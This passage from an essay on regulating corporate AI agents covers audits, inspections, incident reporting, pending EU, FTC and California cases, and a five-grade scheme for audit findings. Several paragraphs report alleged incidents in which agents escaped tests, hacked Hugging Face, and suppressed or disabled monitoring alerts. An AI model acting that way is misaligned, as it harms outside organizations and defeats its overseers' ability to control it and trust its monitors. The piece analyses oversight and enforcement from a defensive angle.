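The best part of the audit is the Comptroller's test calls, which showed that the city's complaint system lost most of what people reported. Without those calls, the city might have concluded from the few complaints it received that employers were behaving well.

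The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt write that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, whereas *Null Compliance* describes it as having no such power. If the department was unsure whether it had this power, that would help explain why it rarely tried to use it.

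The city has had similar trouble with its own software. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman responded that the city's latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That may be progress, but it doesn't show how many tools are missing from the report.

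### Rules that policymakers may not mean

In *Do policymakers mean what they say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) argue that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organizations to adopt it only for show. Decoupling theory, by contrast, usually assumes that policymakers want organizations to take their rules seriously. Promoting a practice this way works when everyone has the background knowledge to understand the unstated expectation. Otherwise, some organizations may follow a harmful rule literally, which the paper calls an "institutional accident".

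For example, a legislator might reassure voters by backing a rule that a person must approve every action an AI agent takes, while assuming that companies will just have someone glance at a dashboard. A company that followed the rule literally would find its agent useless. Ramoglou and colleagues think that helping policymakers get better at making rules they don't expect companies to follow literally could protect organizations from practices based on dangerous myths.

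The argument is theoretical, and silent expectations are hard to prove because an underfunded regulator behaves much like one that never meant to enforce the rule. But the arrangement clearly harms the customers and voters who are reassured by the rule and don't know that no one means to enforce it. If following a rule would do harm, repealing it would be more honest than leaving it unenforced.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* proposes that regulation can reduce a company's control over its AI systems in four ways. Authority spreads across legal, compliance, security and ethics teams until nobody clearly holds it. Companies put their effort into visible structures, such as committees without a veto. They depend more on outside vendors whose models they can't inspect. And each added layer of review delays intervention when something goes wrong.

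The hypothesis is conceptual and untested. Dependence on vendors seems to have the weakest link to regulation, since building AI models is so expensive that companies would rent them anyway. Short and Toffel's finding that heavily inspected plants were more likely to keep their promises is also evidence against the hypothesis, although inspection is only one kind of regulation.

The claim about slower intervention is plausible, and an examiner could test it. In the retailer's shutdown drill, the engineer spent 23 minutes finding a manager who could authorize a stop. If a new rule also required sign-off from the legal department, the next drill would show whether authorization took longer. Timing drills at many companies before and after such a rule, and at similar companies it didn't cover, would be a fair test of part of the hypothesis. Meanwhile, a regulator who requires another committee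 should at least ask whether it can stop the agent and how long that would take.

### What regulators can reward, check and punish

Regulators can answer Krawiec most directly by giving credit only for controls that a company has shown to work. The case for this rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, because nobody has compared regulators who do this with regulators who don't. Companies would respond by proving something easy. The retailer might submit a flawless record for refunds requested by chat and leave out lost parcels. So the regulator has to choose the claim to be proved and the period it covers, and preferably the test cases.

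Unannounced inspection has better evidence. In Gujarat, surprise rechecks were part of a set of changes that made pollution audits much more accurate. Companies may learn to recognize inspectors, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. They may also object that giving inspectors access to live systems creates a security risk. That risk is real, but it usually justifies limiting inspectors to read-only access, not giving companies advance warning.

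Penalties for false statements work differently, because the regulator doesn't need to decide which controls a company should have, only to show that the company lied about the ones it claimed. The penalties against Volkswagen and Facebook show that governments can win large sums from companies that mislead them or the public, but they don't show that other companies became more truthful as a result. The easiest way to avoid such a penalty is to say less. A statement like "We take agent safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, so these penalties need to be paired with a requirement that companies make specific statements.

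Incident reporting gives regulators information that no inspection could, but companies will hold back if every report leads to a fine. American aviation addresses this problem with a reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations to it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected a great many reports, but the reports can't show how common each problem is because reporting is voluntary.

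AI companies could adapt to a reporting duty by defining incidents narrowly. One official American definition, for example, would exclude a case in which a fraudster tricked the agent into splitting a refund. A regulator could ask how many cases the company considered and rejected, then read a few of them. The regulator should also protect the report but not the conduct it describes, or a company could report a reckless decision and claim immunity for it.

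Whistleblowers are valuable when the evidence is inside the company and nobody outside knows to ask for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The difference therefore suggests that rewards matter, though healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too.

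A company might try to prevent reports by using strict nondisclosure agreements or by letting few people know enough to report anything. Agents could leave fewer such people, even if nobody intends it. If one engineer and an agent do work that used to need 30 clerks, there are 29 fewer people who might notice something wrong. Regulators may therefore need to rely more on inspection and records as agents take over more work.

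### Powers and cases in Europe and the United States

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, after their agents escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is still assessing the answers.

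The case may depend on whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Lawyers had already questioned this in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the exemption applies, companies will have a reason to describe more of their work as research, much as New York employers could decide that their software only assisted a human.

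In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including misleading claims about safety. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A company can't simply decline a subpoena, as it can a request for voluntary access. The subpoenas don't show that either company broke the law.

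California has gone furthest, suing OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

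Most of this is an allegation of policy-practice decoupling that a court hasn't yet ruled on. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also describes OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent can switch off a monitor, that monitor is weak evidence of control, even if it works perfectly until then.

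According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap may reflect concealment or different definitions of an incident. To find out, an examiner would need the full list of incidents and OpenAI's reason for omitting each undisclosed one. The attorney general complains that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of the incidents.

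California is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. That would total about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if the court counted only the 80 incidents, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement. The court orders California seeks may matter more, because they could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

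None of these cases would directly help an examiner at the retailer. The European rules on general-purpose models apply to the developer of the model inside the refund agent. The retailer is more likely to be subject to the audit clauses in its own contracts and, because of what it tells customers about refunds, to consumer protection law.

### A duty to have a framework and a duty to follow it

California also has a law for the largest AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). It took effect in January 2026 and requires them to publish a framework for managing serious risks and then follow it. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether it follows the framework usually requires the company's internal records.

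Public records can sometimes give regulators reason to ask whether a company follows its own safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI then released several models without assigning any tiers. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under another policy, its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that policy doesn't cover loss of control.

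OpenAI says that it is confident it complied and that the published framework explains how its existing practices fit legal requirements. It may have assigned the tiers privately. A regulator could settle much of the dispute by asking for the tier assignments and their dates. If they exist and predate the releases, only the question of publication remains. If OpenAI wrote them after the Midas Project complained, the framework wasn't governing those releases.

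SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that "it's totally up to [companies] to choose what the rules are." The more strictly California enforces a company's duty to follow its own framework, the more the company gains from writing a vague one. A developer that promises four risk ratings for every model takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider relevant risks".

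Regulators can reduce this problem by setting a minimum, such as a list of risks that every framework must cover and the evidence a company must keep for each. They could also require a company to give notice and a reason before it weakens a promise. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to make it stronger. Regulators can judge that request by whether the new wording would let somebody prove OpenAI wrong.

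Following a framework doesn't guarantee less harm, so lawmakers could also require results where someone can measure them. That would be practical for wrongful refunds, but not yet for the chance that an AI system escapes human control.

### A finding with five grades

"Compliant" is a poor word for an examiner's conclusion, because it could refer to any of these duties. A regulator could instead ask examiners to give each control one of five grades. The examples come from the retailer's invented records and the courier check it tried later.

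| Grade | Evidence the examiner needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | She asked for the control and looked for it, and found neither a rule nor a mechanism | In March, nothing limited the total refunded on one order |
| On paper | A written rule, and evidence that it wasn't carried out | The March policy covered lost parcels, but 140 large refunds for them went out without approval |
| Operating | Production records for the whole period, starting from outcomes, plus planted violations | On the remaining routes, reviewers approved 9,380 of 9,395 large refunds before payment, and the system later held all ten planted chat requests |
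| Effective | Evidence that the control operates, and a comparison showing less harm because of it | The courier check, if wrongful refunds keep falling faster where it runs |
| Not determinable | A list of what she asked for and why she couldn't get it | Approvals from January to June, when the retailer refused to provide payment records |

(The figure of 9,395 leaves out lost parcels, the old pilot account, the marketing department's agent and permitted recalls.)

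The examiner should grade each route separately, because an overall average can hide a route with no control. Reviewers or valid waivers covered 97.7 percent of all the large refunds in March, but the old pilot account had no approval step, so a fraudster who found it could get refunds through without approval. Before testing starts, the regulator should also decide how many failures she will tolerate in a control graded "operating". The 15 late approvals on the remaining routes amount to a failure rate of 0.16 percent, which might be acceptable for refunds but not for deleting medical records.

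A claim that a control is "effective" should include a number. The retailer's reviewers stopped an estimated 420 of 1,390 bad requests in March, which prevented some losses, but a reader told only that they were "effective" might think they stopped nearly all of them.

Each grade calls for a different response. If a control is absent, the regulator can require one or decide that the risk is too small to justify it. If a control exists only on paper, the regulator can order the company to implement it, and add a penalty if the company told customers it was already working. If a control operates but doesn't reduce harm, the company needs to redesign it. Only companies with effective controls deserve leniency and fewer inspections.

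Regulators have to be careful with a finding of "not determinable". If it brings milder treatment than "on paper", a company with damaging records will refuse to hand them over, and a company that kept none will benefit. A company that caused the gap in evidence should get no credit for the control, and regulators should use whatever legal power they have to get the evidence. The company shouldn't be penalized if the gap exists only because the examiner ran out of time.

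A grade also goes out of date. A grade of "operating" based on the retailer's records from March would have been correct in June, but wrong for most large refunds once the summer backlog exception began in July. So each grade should come with the period it covers and a list of changes that would invalidate it, such as a new AI model, a new limit or a new way to pay customers. If the company makes one of those changes, the grade returns to "not determinable" until somebody tests the control again.
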